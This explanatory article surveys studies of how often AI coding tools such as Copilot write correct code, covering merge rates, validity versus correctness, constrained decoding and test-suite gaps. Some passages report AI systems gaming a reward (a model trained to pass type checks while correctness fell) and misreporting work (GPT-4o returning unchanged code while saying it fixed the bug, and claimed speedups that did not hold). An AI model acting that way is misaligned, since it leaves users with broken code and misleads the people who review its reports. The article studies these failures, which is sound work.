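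The agent's setup also had a large effect on the overall merge rate. At first, its restricted environment blocked the downloads it needed to build the project, so it submitted code it could neither compile nor test. The merge rate was 38.1% before the team first changed this setup and 69% afterwards, though newer models and better choices of task probably also contributed. Toub found that the agent made more mistakes in C++ than in C#, whose compiler catches more errors. The agent also ran only on Linux, so it couldn't test code written for Windows.

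The most recent figure is from Amplifying's *github copilot* (2026), a page that tracks public activity on GitHub. Between 10 August and 4 October 2026, 68.2% of 115,560 pull requests by Copilot's agent were merged. These came from public projects of all kinds, so the increase from 43.0% doesn't measure how much the agent improved.

### How far a merge rate measures correctness

A merge records someone's decision to accept a change, and maintainers can merge faulty code or reject correct code. They close many pull requests for reasons unrelated to errors in the code. Ehsani and colleagues read a random sample of rejected requests from all five agents, of which 562 were still accessible. Of these, 228 had no meaningful human engagement, 142 duplicated other work, and only 133 had a problem with the code, usually a failed build or test.

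*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes another study in which functional failures were the most common reason for rejection. That study covered only rejected requests with review comments, so it left out the many that nobody discussed.

Sometimes a maintainer rejects code that does exactly what the task required. Toub asked Copilot's agent to make .NET reject certain unusual search patterns. The agent made the change cleanly, but it had to alter existing tests that showed the old behaviour was intentional. Toub closed the pull request because the task itself was a mistake.

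Conversely, maintainers can merge code that is wrong or incomplete. In one case, the agent correctly fixed a reported bug in decoding Base64, a way of writing data as text, and maintainers merged the fix. The developer who had reported the bug later found variations of it that the fix didn't cover.

Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged changes in which agents, including Copilot's, claimed to have made software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement by the team's criterion, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. All 30 included changes to the tests, so the problem wasn't simply that nobody had written any. The sample is small, and performance is harder to judge from reading code than most other properties, so the share of failures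 may be different for ordinary bug fixes.

The team managed to re-run 23 of the rejected changes and confirmed the claimed improvement in six. They also found that a project's history predicted merging better than a change's content did. Projects that had merged few of the agents' earlier requests merged 33% of these performance fixes, while projects that had merged nearly all of the earlier requests merged 84%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates also vary with a project's stage of development.

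Merged pull requests also often combine the agent's work with changes made by people. In dotnet/runtime, this was true of 280 of the 535 merged requests. The agent's initial version was merged unchanged in about 30% of the merged requests for which the team had a full history. A merge rate is therefore closer to the success rate of a team with several attempts than to pass@1.

A merge is stronger evidence of correct code if the review was careful, but the amount of review varies widely. Merged Copilot pull requests in dotnet/runtime received 16.5 comments on average. Across public GitHub, Amplifying found a formal review record for only 4.2% of Copilot's merged pull requests, though people may have read the others without leaving one.

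A useful test passes when the program is right and fails when it is wrong, but a reviewer usually sees only that it passes. Toub warns that Copilot's agent can write tests that treat an existing bug as the expected behaviour. Such a test passes at first and fails once someone fixes the bug. The 75.6% merge rate for tests therefore doesn't measure the share of tests that check the right thing.

How often maintainers revert, or undo, merged changes is a partial check on correctness. In dotnet/runtime, they reverted three of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). The agent's low revert rate is reassuring about serious breakage, but it doesn't count errors that nobody has noticed or that a later change corrected.

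### The rates side by side

Rates in this table are percentages, and slashes separate results in the order of the languages or tasks listed. A dash marks a missing figure. Merge rates are in brackets because they don't measure correctness. Validity rates are the percentage of programs that raised no error, and those for Nguyen and Nadi are upper limits. Siroš and colleagues' rates exclude problems for which Copilot made no suggestion.

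| Study | Year | Task | Language | Attempts allowed | Valid | Fully correct | Partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yetistiren and colleagues | 2022 | HumanEval | Python | 1 | 91.5 | 28.7 | 51.2 |
| Döderlein and colleagues | 2022 | HumanEval | Python | 1 | — | 31.1 | — |
| Yetiştiren and colleagues (newer Copilot) | 2023 | HumanEval | Python | 1 | 91.5 | 46.3 | 23.2 |
| Nguyen and Nadi | 2022 | 33 LeetCode problems | Java / Python / C / JavaScript | 1 | 97.0 / 84.8 / 66.7 / 66.7 | 57.6 / 42.4 / 39.4 / 27.3 | 33.3 / 39.4 / 27.3 / 33.3 |
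| Döderlein and colleagues | 2022 | 300 LeetCode problems | Java / C++ / Python | 1 | — | 46.3 / 45.3 / 33.7 | — |
| Siroš and colleagues | 2024 | 1,760 LeetCode problems | Java / C++ / Python / Rust | 1 | — | 59.9 / 58.0 / 55.4 / 45.1 | — |
| Siroš and colleagues | 2024 | 1,760 LeetCode problems | Java / C++ / Python / Rust | Every suggestion (5 to 10 on average) | — | 76.7 / 74.5 / 69.0 / 66.9 | 21.6 / 22.8 / 22.6 / 25.3 |
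| Mo and colleagues | 2025 | 2,033 LeetCode problems | Java / JavaScript / Python / C | — | — | 57.7 / 54.1 / 41.0 / 29.7 | — |
| Diehl and colleagues (ChatGPT, not Copilot) | 2024 | Integration / equation solver / parallel heat simulation | Nine languages | 1, often with repairs by hand | — | 56 / 89 / 52 | — |
| *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* | 2025 | Students changing existing code | — | — | — | — | — (6.30 tests passed on average) |
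| Ehsani and colleagues | 2026 | Agent's pull requests, many projects | Various | Revisions allowed | — | — (43.0 merged) | — |
| Microsoft | 2026 | Agent's pull requests, dotnet/runtime | Mainly C# and C++ | Revisions allowed | — | — (67.9 merged) | — |
| Microsoft | 2026 | Agent's test-writing, dotnet/runtime | Mainly C# and C++ | Revisions allowed | — | — (75.6 merged) | — |
| Amplifying | 2026 | Agent's pull requests, public GitHub | Various | Revisions allowed | — | — (68.2 merged) | — |
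| — | — | Introductory course exercises | — | — | — | — | — |
| — | — | Data analysis | — | — | — | — | — |

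## Why does valid code so often do the wrong thing?

A program has to be valid before it can be correct, so a tool's correct rate is the product of two other rates:

correct rate = valid rate × correct rate among valid programs

Most of Copilot's failures in its first run on HumanEval were programs that ran without an error. Copilot produced valid programs for 91.5% of the problems, and 31.3% of those programs were correct, so its overall correct rate was 28.7%. If all 14 invalid programs had been valid and had succeeded as often as the rest, the correct rate would have risen to 31.3%, a gain of less than three percentage points.

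In the 2023 comparison, the valid rates of Copilot, CodeWhisperer and ChatGPT differed by about three percentage points, while their correct rates differed by as much as 34. Among valid programs, 34% of CodeWhisperer's were correct, 51% of Copilot's and 70% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT solved 2.1 times as many problems as CodeWhisperer, though its valid rate was only 1.03 times as high.

Making every program valid would raise a model's correct rate by its share of invalid programs multiplied by the correct rate among its valid ones. Each invalid program therefore lowers a good model's correct rate more than a poor one's. ChatGPT would have gained 4.7 points, although it had fewer invalid programs than Copilot.

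Newer models show the same pattern. Zhang and Kothari (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, gave six models 944 LeetCode problems and submitted one program per problem in each of five languages. These are the Python results, in per cent:

| Model | No compile or runtime error | Accepted | Wrong answer | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 89.3 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
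| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 86.6 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 85.5 | 10.5 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.3 | 85.1 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 96.9 | 74.6 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6 | 54.8 | 32.9 | 9.5 |

The models' valid rates differ by less than three percentage points, but their acceptance rates differ by more than 34. Llama 3.3 had a slightly higher valid rate than Qwen2.5-Coder, but its acceptance rate on LeetCode was about 20 points lower.

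The first column combines compile and runtime errors because compile errors alone would be misleading. Zhang and Kothari report no compile errors in Python for any model and attribute this to the language's forgiving syntax. A more likely reason is that LeetCode records Python's syntax errors as runtime errors, since Nguyen and Nadi, who also used LeetCode, treat Python as having no compile errors.

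### Why grammar is easier to learn than behaviour

A language's grammar is the same in every program. A colon follows `def digit_sum(n)` whatever the function does, and every Python file in the training data contains more examples of this rule. The text just before a token usually determines what the grammar allows next.

A function's correct behavior depends on the request, which may be unlike anything in the training data. In the digit-sum example, `str(n)` and `str(abs(n))` are both grammatical and common. Only the instruction to ignore a minus sign makes the second one correct, and in a real project such an instruction could be hundreds of lines away or in another file.

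Models also sometimes write familiar code that doesn't fit the problem. In HumanEval problem 66, Copilot used the standard expression for a letter's position in the alphabet instead of its ASCII code. Nobody has shown why, but a model can easily reproduce a pattern it has seen many times, even where it doesn't belong.

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) measured how rarely models break the rules of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. They used software to check each token a model picked. The first pick could lead to a well-typed program 99.4% of the time for Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and 99.9% of the time for the larger Gemma 2 27B. Yet Gemma 2 2B solved only 29.1% of the HumanEval problems in TypeScript.

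### What is wrong with code that parses?

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short problems. On average, 6% of the compile errors were syntax errors and the other 94% were type-checking errors, which here include the use of undeclared names. Syntax errors accounted for 3.5% of all failures.

Type errors don't explain most of the remaining failures either. When the models wrote functions from a description, about 2,540 programs failed, judging by the published pass rates, and only 540 of those did not compile. The rest, nearly four in five, had passed TypeScript's type checker.

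*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) recorded the result of every test when six models attempted 1,651 contest problems in five languages. GPT-4.1-mini's Python code passed 70% of the tests on average, gave a wrong answer on 23%, ran out of time on 5% and crashed on 2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's code gave fewer wrong answers (18%) but ran out of time more often (20%). Neither model had a measurable rate of compile errors in Python, so this difference doesn't show up in their rates of valid code.

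The team also looked for common causes among the failures. Their list is shorter than the 17 types into which Mo and colleagues sorted Copilot's LeetCode errors, but it comes from newer models:

- missing imports
- integer overflow, where a result is too large for its number type
- positions outside an array
- brute-force algorithms, which try every possibility and become too slow on large inputs

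Nogueira and colleagues call these errors fundamental and easy to avoid. However, each depends on something outside the faulty line, such as the length of the array, the imports at the top of the file or the largest input the task allows. A compiler catches some missing imports, depending on the language, but it usually accepts an overflow like the one in the Java program that squared one million. A brute-force program may be right on every small input, including the examples in the prompt.

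Some failures happen because the prompt leaves out a requirement. Zhang and Kothari picked 202 problems that need a fast algorithm and added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to optimize time complexity (how the running time grows with the input). DeepSeek-R1's share of Java programs that were too slow fell from 5.0% to 1.5%, or from ten programs to three. The sentence made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even with the added sentence, Llama 3.3 wrote Python that was too slow for 40% of the problems, probably because it lacked the faster algorithms.

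### Forcing the code to be valid

If invalid code were the main obstacle, preventing it would make many more programs correct. Constrained decoding makes it possible to test this. It changes the way software picks each token, without changing the model:

1. The software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, as usual.
2. A checker works out whether the program so far, with this token added, could still grow into a valid program.
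3. If it could, the software keeps the token and asks the model for the next one.
4. If it couldn't, the software sets that token's probability to zero and picks again from the rest.
5. The software accepts the token that ends the program only when the program is complete and valid.

An ordinary compiler can't do the second step because it expects a whole program. Mündler and colleagues therefore wrote a checker for partial TypeScript programs. One of their examples is a function that should report whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model has written this much:

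```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The table shows five ways to continue, and whether a checker for grammar alone and a checker for types would allow them.

| Next text | Grammar | Types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejected | rejected | The bracket after `parseInt` is still open |
| `ber` | allowed | rejected | It turns `num` into `number`, which the program hasn't declared |
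| `()` | allowed | rejected | `num` is a number, so the program can't call it |
| `, 10)` | allowed | rejected | `parseInt` takes text, and `num` is a number |
| `.toString()` | allowed | allowed | It converts the number to text |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B generated the fourth option, and the program did not compile. The type checker records each variable's type and searches for operations that lead from the available type to the required one. Here it finds that `toString` turns a number into text. With the other options blocked, CodeLlama used `toString` and completed the program correctly.

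Despite the type error, the original call in this example would have worked in plain JavaScript, because `parseInt` converts a number to text by itself. A type error can mean that the program would misbehave, or only that it broke a typing rule.

A type rule can also reveal a missing case. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop to find the largest divisor of a number but returned nothing if the loop found none. TypeScript required the function to return a number on every path, so the checker did not allow it to end there. The model added `return 1;`, which was the right answer for that case.

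When models wrote functions from a description, type constraints removed 75% of compile errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have removed only 9% and 5%. Correctness improved much less, with pass@1 rising by 3.5% in relative terms, or about two percentage points. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. When models translated Python functions into TypeScript, the relative gain was 5.0% according to the paper's detailed results and 5.5% according to its introduction.

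The relative gain was 37% on a third task, repairing programs that had failed to compile. Every program started out invalid, so there was far more for the constraints to fix.

The experiment also tests the Copilot calculation's assumption that repaired programs succeed as often as others. Among programs that compiled only with constraints, 17 of 26 (65%) by Gemma 2 27B and 15 of 21 (71%) by Qwen2.5 32B passed their tests. The rates for programs that compiled without constraints were somewhat higher, at 72% and 81%. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, constraints made 59 more programs compile, but only about seven of them were correct. A program with type errors is often based on a wrong interpretation of the problem too, so the estimate of nearly three points for Copilot is probably too high.

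### When the constraints do harm

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same TypeScript checker on the same six models and found that it made the code worse. They generated more than 100,000 programs, with ten runs for each combination of model and settings. The correct rate was lower with constraints in every combination, and in all but two the difference was statistically significant. These are the HumanEval results at a temperature of 0.1, in per cent:

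| Model | Compiles, free | Compiles, constrained | Correct, free | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8 | 90.7 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.6 | 92.7 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98.3 | 94.6 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 98.3 | 95.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6 | 94.9 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1 | 90.9 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

This happens because the checker covers only part of TypeScript. It rejects some programs that the real compiler accepts, including those that call a function before defining it. Biagiola and colleagues ran it on 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written freely and that compiled, and it rejected 982 (23%).

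One example is HumanEval's palindrome problem, where Gemma 2 2B, like Copilot, tends to call a helper function before defining it. With constraints, the model wrote `is`, but the checker blocked the rest of `isPalindrome` because that function didn't exist yet. The model then completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time or tokens, which is why constraints could even lower the compile rate.

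The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies constrained different sets of programs. Mündler and colleagues applied constraints only to programs that had already failed to compile and left the rest unchanged. This kept the 23% of good programs that their checker would have rejected. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the start. Together, the results support using this checker for a second attempt after a compile error, but not for every program.

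Biagiola and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to try to teach two models to satisfy the type checker. A program earned 1 if it passed the type check and 0 if it didn't, whatever it computed. After training, when generating without constraints, Gemma 2 2B's compile rate on HumanEval rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, but its correct rate fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. Qwen2.5 32B's correct rate hardly changed. The training problems came from the same benchmarks as the test problems, which should have made improvement easier. Gemma got better at what the reward measured, as did the models that learned to collect a small reward for any program that ran.

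Their last experiment used a checker that covers the whole grammar of TOML, a simple format for configuration files. The models had to write 100 files from descriptions, and a file counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Model | Valid, free | Valid, constrained | Correct, free | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.9 | 87.2 | 31.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.8 | 93.4 | 40.3 | 41.3 |
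| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 91.7 | 91.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Here the multiplication at the start of this section predicts the result well. Among Gemma 2 2B's valid files, 53% were correct without constraints and 55% with them, so almost all of its gain came from having more valid files. The 80-billion-parameter model gained nothing, because it already made almost no syntax errors and its invalid files were nearly all ones that it didn't finish in time.

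The team then removed the optional space before an equals sign from the TOML grammar, which doesn't change what a file means. Qwen3-Coder-Next's correct rate fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because the model ran out of time. Forbidding comments had no such effect. The model had evidently learned to write the space so consistently that it could barely continue without it. This fits the view that models learn the surface form of code very thoroughly, including details that don't affect what the code does.

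### Other ways to use the compiler

Another weakness of constrained decoding is that it can reject a token because of a mistake in earlier code, which the model can't go back and change. The model also gets no explanation for the rejection. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Rust, which doesn't let a program change a piece of text if it will later use a variable that already refers to part of that text. In the example, the model writes code that makes `tag` refer to the start of a message, deletes that part of the message, and then tries to use `tag`. A token-by-token checker blocks the last step, but the mistake is in the earlier lines.

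They instead close the unfinished program with placeholders, run the real Rust compiler on it, and give the model the error message while it is still writing. The model can then revise the earlier line and make `tag` a separate copy. They tested seven models on translating C projects into Rust and on using recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, giving compiler feedback during writing reduced compile errors and improved correctness compared with giving it after the code was finished.

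Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) check more than types in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*. They designed a small, strictly typed version of the language Lua for writing video game features. With some restrictions on the language, their checker can guarantee that a generated script runs to completion without errors. "Correctness" in their title means this guarantee. It doesn't cover whether a new weapon or spell works as described, because the checker has no rule connecting the description to the code.

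### Where invalid code is still a large obstacle

Most of the results so far come from popular languages and short tasks. PROBE used the same problems in all five of its languages, so it shows how much the language matters. The table compares its strongest model with Qwen2.5 14B, a general-purpose model that runs on modest hardware. The figures are percentages. "Passed" is the mean pass fraction, and the last column for each model is that figure divided by the share of programs that compiled.

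| Language | GPT-4.1-mini: did not compile | Passed | Passed, if compiled | Qwen2.5 14B: did not compile | Passed | Passed, if compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0 | 70 | 70 | 1 | 38 | 38 |
| Java | 2 | 69 | 70 | 18 | 35 | 43 |
| C++ | 3 | 68 | 70 | 26 | 35 | 47 |
| C | 7 | 65 | 70 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Rust | 6 | 67 | 71 | 42 | 24 | 41 |

When GPT-4.1-mini's code compiled, it passed about 70% of the tests in every language. The model's results differ slightly between languages, almost entirely because of compile errors, and its other failures seem to depend on the problem.

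Compile errors are a serious obstacle for Qwen2.5 14B. It passed 24% of the tests in Rust and 38% in Python, but among programs that compiled, Rust did slightly better. Python did worse in that comparison partly because 17% of its test runs crashed, and a stricter compiler would have caught some of those errors first. The programs that compiled also probably came from easier problems, since the model's compile-error rate across all five languages rose from 13% on the easiest group of problems to 39% on the hardest.

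Nogueira and colleagues suggest that Rust is hard for small models because its rules are strict and the training data contains less of it. More training on code helps. Rust programs by Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which is specialized for code, failed to compile 29% of the time, compared with 42% for the general-purpose model of the same size. Stronger models also had trouble with harder Rust problems. Mündler and colleagues cite a test in which 18% of programs by OpenAI's o1-mini and 39% of those by DeepSeek-R1 did not compile.

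Compile errors are also the easiest failures to repair. PROBE gave the models up to two chances to revise a failed program. Across all models, this cut compile errors in Rust by eight percentage points and raised pass@1 by six. The share of tests with wrong answers rose by three points, so some of the repaired programs ran but did the wrong thing. In the other languages, the share of wrong answers barely changed.

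The comparison slightly favours compile errors, because the models were given the compiler's full message, but for a wrong answer they were told only that it was wrong, not which input had failed. Even so, a compiler message can usually identify the line that breaks a rule, while a failed test shows only that something in the program led to a bad result.

### Languages made for one field

Validity is a greater problem in domain-specific languages, which are built for one kind of work, such as describing computer chips or querying a database. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 of these languages. It first checked whether each language's own tools accepted the output. To see whether the output also did the task, it then used checks such as simulating a circuit, checking a proof or comparing query results.

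On average, the tools accepted 31.4% of the outputs, and 11.6% of the outputs did the task. Zhou and colleagues call the first figure a syntax pass rate, but for some languages the check includes a trial run, so the rate measures more than syntax. The models ranged from Qwen3 1.7B to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 and included no leading closed model, so these averages are little guide to the best performance now possible.

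The average combines two different problems. In OpenQASM 3 (quantum circuits) and UFL (equations in physical simulations), the tools rejected almost everything. In Nextflow (biological data processing) and Behavior Tree XML (robot control), the tools often accepted the output, but almost none of it did the task. Behavior Tree XML files are easy to format correctly, but the success rate was only 0.7%, because the robot's behaviour depends on which conditions and actions the file contains and how they are arranged.

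Besides structural errors, Zhou and colleagues describe two other recurring causes of failure. One, which they call "syntactic deception", occurs when a language looks like a familiar one but works differently. Models completed 42% of the tasks in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, but far fewer in Verilog-A, a similar-looking language for analogue circuits. The other cause is interference from older versions of a language. In SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems, models often wrote in the style of version 1, which they had probably seen more of.

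Differences between languages accounted for 77% of the variation in success rates, and differences between models for 8%. These shares call for some caution because each language has its own tasks and grading method. A language could score badly because its tasks were hard.

The team tried several remedies on five of the languages. The best was to add relevant documentation and examples to the prompt, then let the model repair its answer using the evaluator's feedback, which raised the acceptance rate by 34 percentage points and the success rate by 16. Documentation without feedback raised the success rate by eight points, and feedback without documentation raised it by only four, because a model can't learn a missing concept just from being told that something is wrong. In Behavior Tree XML, documentation made the outputs look more like valid examples, but the robot's actions were still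 arranged incorrectly.

The table applies the calculation from the Copilot example to several of these cases. The last column shows how many percentage points perfect validity would add if the repaired programs succeeded as often as the others.

| Case | Valid (%) | Correct (%) | Correct among valid (%) | Possible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, Python on LeetCode | 97.6 | 54.8 | 56 | 1.4 |
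| Copilot in 2022, HumanEval | 91.5 | 28.7 | 31 | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT in 2023, HumanEval | 93.3 | 65.2 | 70 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Rust (share of tests passed) | 58 | 24 | 41 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, TOML files | 58.9 | 31.3 | 53 | 22 |
| Seven models, 18 domain-specific languages | 31.4 | 11.6 | 37 | 25 |

"Valid" means something slightly different in each study, and the gains are probably overestimates, for the reason that Gemma 2 2B's repaired TypeScript programs illustrate. But the contrast is too large for these two problems to explain. In the last row, more than 60% of the outputs would be wrong even if all of them were valid.

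### What a valid rate is good for

A model's correct rate can't exceed its valid rate. If a language's tools accept 31% of a model's programs, at most 31% can be correct. A low valid rate is therefore enough to show that a model isn't ready for a language, but a model with a high valid rate may not be ready either.

Syntactic validity is easy to measure because a parser or compiler needs no expected outputs. An evaluator can check thousands of programs, even in a language for which nobody has written tests. For the same reason, it makes sense to compile programs before testing them and to discard or repair those that don't compile.

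A sudden fall in validity can be a sign of a problem other than poor programming, such as the bad formatting around some of GPT-3's code for APPS. A library update can also suddenly reduce the share of code that compiles if the model still uses the old names.

The valid rate is most informative when reported with the correct rate among valid programs, because a low valid rate and a low correct rate need different fixes. If a model's OpenQASM 3 code fails to parse, it is sensible to try giving the model documentation for the right version and the parser's error messages. When its behaviour trees load without errors but the robot does the wrong thing, it helps to add a clearer description of the task and a test of what the robot does.

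## Is code that passes every test correct?

Often it is, but passing the tests doesn't prove it. A failed test shows that a program breaks its specification on at least one input, provided the expected answer is right. A passed test rules out an error on that input only. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval. Problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's function worked like this:

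```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    common_elements.sort()
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The first two lines of the body already produce the required sorted list. The last line then converts that list to a set and back, so it can lose its order because Python's sets don't preserve order.

| First list | Second list | Required | Returned |
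|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three rows are HumanEval tests, and the function passes all of that problem's tests. The fourth row is a new input. The usual version of Python keeps a small set in eight slots and normally chooses the slot for a small positive number by its remainder after division by 8. So 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order, while 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1 and 6.

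Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests per second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

A sample of inputs can still reveal common errors. If a program fails on a share *q* of inputs, it passes all of *n* randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A program that fails on one input in ten has a 43% chance of passing eight tests but practically no chance of passing 764, while one that fails on one input in a thousand has a 47% chance of passing 764.

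### HumanEval with eighty times more tests

Liu and colleagues made the first large measurement of how many wrong programs HumanEval's tests let through. Their system, EvalPlus, added tests in four steps:

1. ChatGPT received each problem's reference solution and some existing test inputs, with a request for difficult new ones. This produced about 30 inputs per problem.
2. Software made small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more.
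3. The software discarded inputs that the problem doesn't allow. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team wrote the conditions by hand, such as *n* > 0.
4. The evaluators ran each generated program and the reference solution on the same inputs, and counted any difference as a failure.

The result was HumanEval+, which raised the average from 9.6 tests per problem, by the team's count, to 764.1.

Because the fourth step relies on the reference solutions, the team rewrote all of them and compared the new versions with the old. They found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, and included these lines:

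```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python groups `and` before `or`, so this condition rejects the 31st of any month, including 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's tests for the problem had exposed the error.

The table shows six of the 26 models the team tested, each generating one program per problem at temperature zero. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, and the final one counts any program that fails HumanEval+ as wrong.

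| Model | HumanEval (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | Fall in points | Relative fall (%) | Wrong programs that HumanEval accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 51 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 27 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 24 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 13 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16 |
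| CodeGen 16B | 32.9 | 26.8 | 6.1 | 18.5 | 8 |

The paper's best-known figures, falls of up to 19.3% in pass@1 and 28.9% in pass@100, are relative. The largest falls in its results table were 12.2 percentage points with one program per problem and 11.0 with a hundred. The table also shows relative falls of about 21% in pass@1 for two small models, slightly above the stated maximum.

The extra tests also changed the ranking. Phind-CodeLlama was behind ChatGPT on HumanEval and ahead of it on HumanEval+.

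HumanEval's tests were worst at catching GPT-4's mistakes, accepting about half of its wrong programs but only 8% of CodeGen's. This is probably because a stronger model's wrong programs work on most inputs and fail only on unusual ones. A test suite that is good enough for weak models may therefore miss too many errors in code from stronger ones.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ to about 16 tests per problem, partly by keeping inputs that had exposed other models' errors, and GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its 76.2% on the full suite. They also tried keeping only enough tests to run the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite (a branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision). GPT-4 scored 86.0% on these tests, so they still missed most of the errors that HumanEval had missed.

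### Test suites in real projects

In an existing project, the test suite mostly checks features that already work, and a new change may have no test of its own. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters by asking three models to redo 212 past commits (recorded changes) from eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. The commits were 187 bug fixes and 25 small new features. Each affected a single function, and the median human-written version was 4 lines long for a fix and 15 for a feature.

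Each model received the original file, the function's name and the commit message, and had one attempt. The team inserted the new function into the project, ran a static analyser, which looks for likely errors without running the code, and then ran the project's tests if it had any. The human-written versions had passed all of these tests.

Two PhD students also inspected every patch independently. They compared each one with the human version and traced what it would do on inputs that triggered the bug or used the new feature. They agreed on every patch.

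| | GPT-4o | Ministral3 14B | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits with a test suite | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| Could not compile or run the tests | 14 | 40 | 59 |
| Failed the tests | 19 | 33 | 21 |
| Passed the tests | 124 | 84 | 77 |
| Pass rate among patches that ran | 86.7% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| Judged correct, of all 212 | 69 (32.5%) | 34 (16.0%) | 48 (22.6%) |
| Passing patches that were wrong | at least 56% | at least 64% | at least 44% |

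The last row is calculated from the results for each project. In FFmpeg, GPT-4o's patches passed all 56 test suites, but the students judged only 10 of its 75 patches correct, so at least 46 of the passing ones must have been wrong. In wolfSSL, all 17 suites passed, but only 3 of 22 patches were correct. The gap was much smaller in jansson, a JSON library, where 15 patches passed and 12 were correct.

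The results are weak because a patch that changes nothing will pass if the commit adds no test for the bug it fixes. GPT-4o left the code unchanged in 15 of the 212 cases and Qwen3-Coder in 47. In one case, a function in Collections-C, a data structure library, could try to compare a key that didn't exist. GPT-4o returned the function unchanged, with a statement that it had fixed the problem.

In another bug, jansson released the memory that held a piece of text and then used the text in an error message. A human fixed this by writing the message before releasing the memory, but none of the three models fixed it. Code like this often seems to work because the released memory may still hold the old text.

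The static analyser had a similar limitation. It reported 159 issues in GPT-4o's code, 61 in the human versions and only 53 in Qwen3-Coder's code. Qwen3-Coder's count was low largely because 44 of its patches were empty or incomplete.

Success rates ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the project and model. GPT-4o did better on new features (13 of 25) than on bug fixes (56 of 187). In FFmpeg, it solved 7 of 45 commits from before its training cutoff and 3 of 30 from after. Chong and colleagues suggest that it relied on fixes it had seen in training, but the difference could easily be chance.

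These are not leading models, and they couldn't run or revise their code. A current agent would probably fix many more of the bugs, which would reduce the share of passing patches that are wrong. But the tests would be no better at detecting a missing fix.

The inspectors also weren't the projects' maintainers, who know more about each change's purpose and can reject a patch for reasons that no test covers. Maintainers miss errors too, as Qi and colleagues found when they re-ran merged performance fixes.

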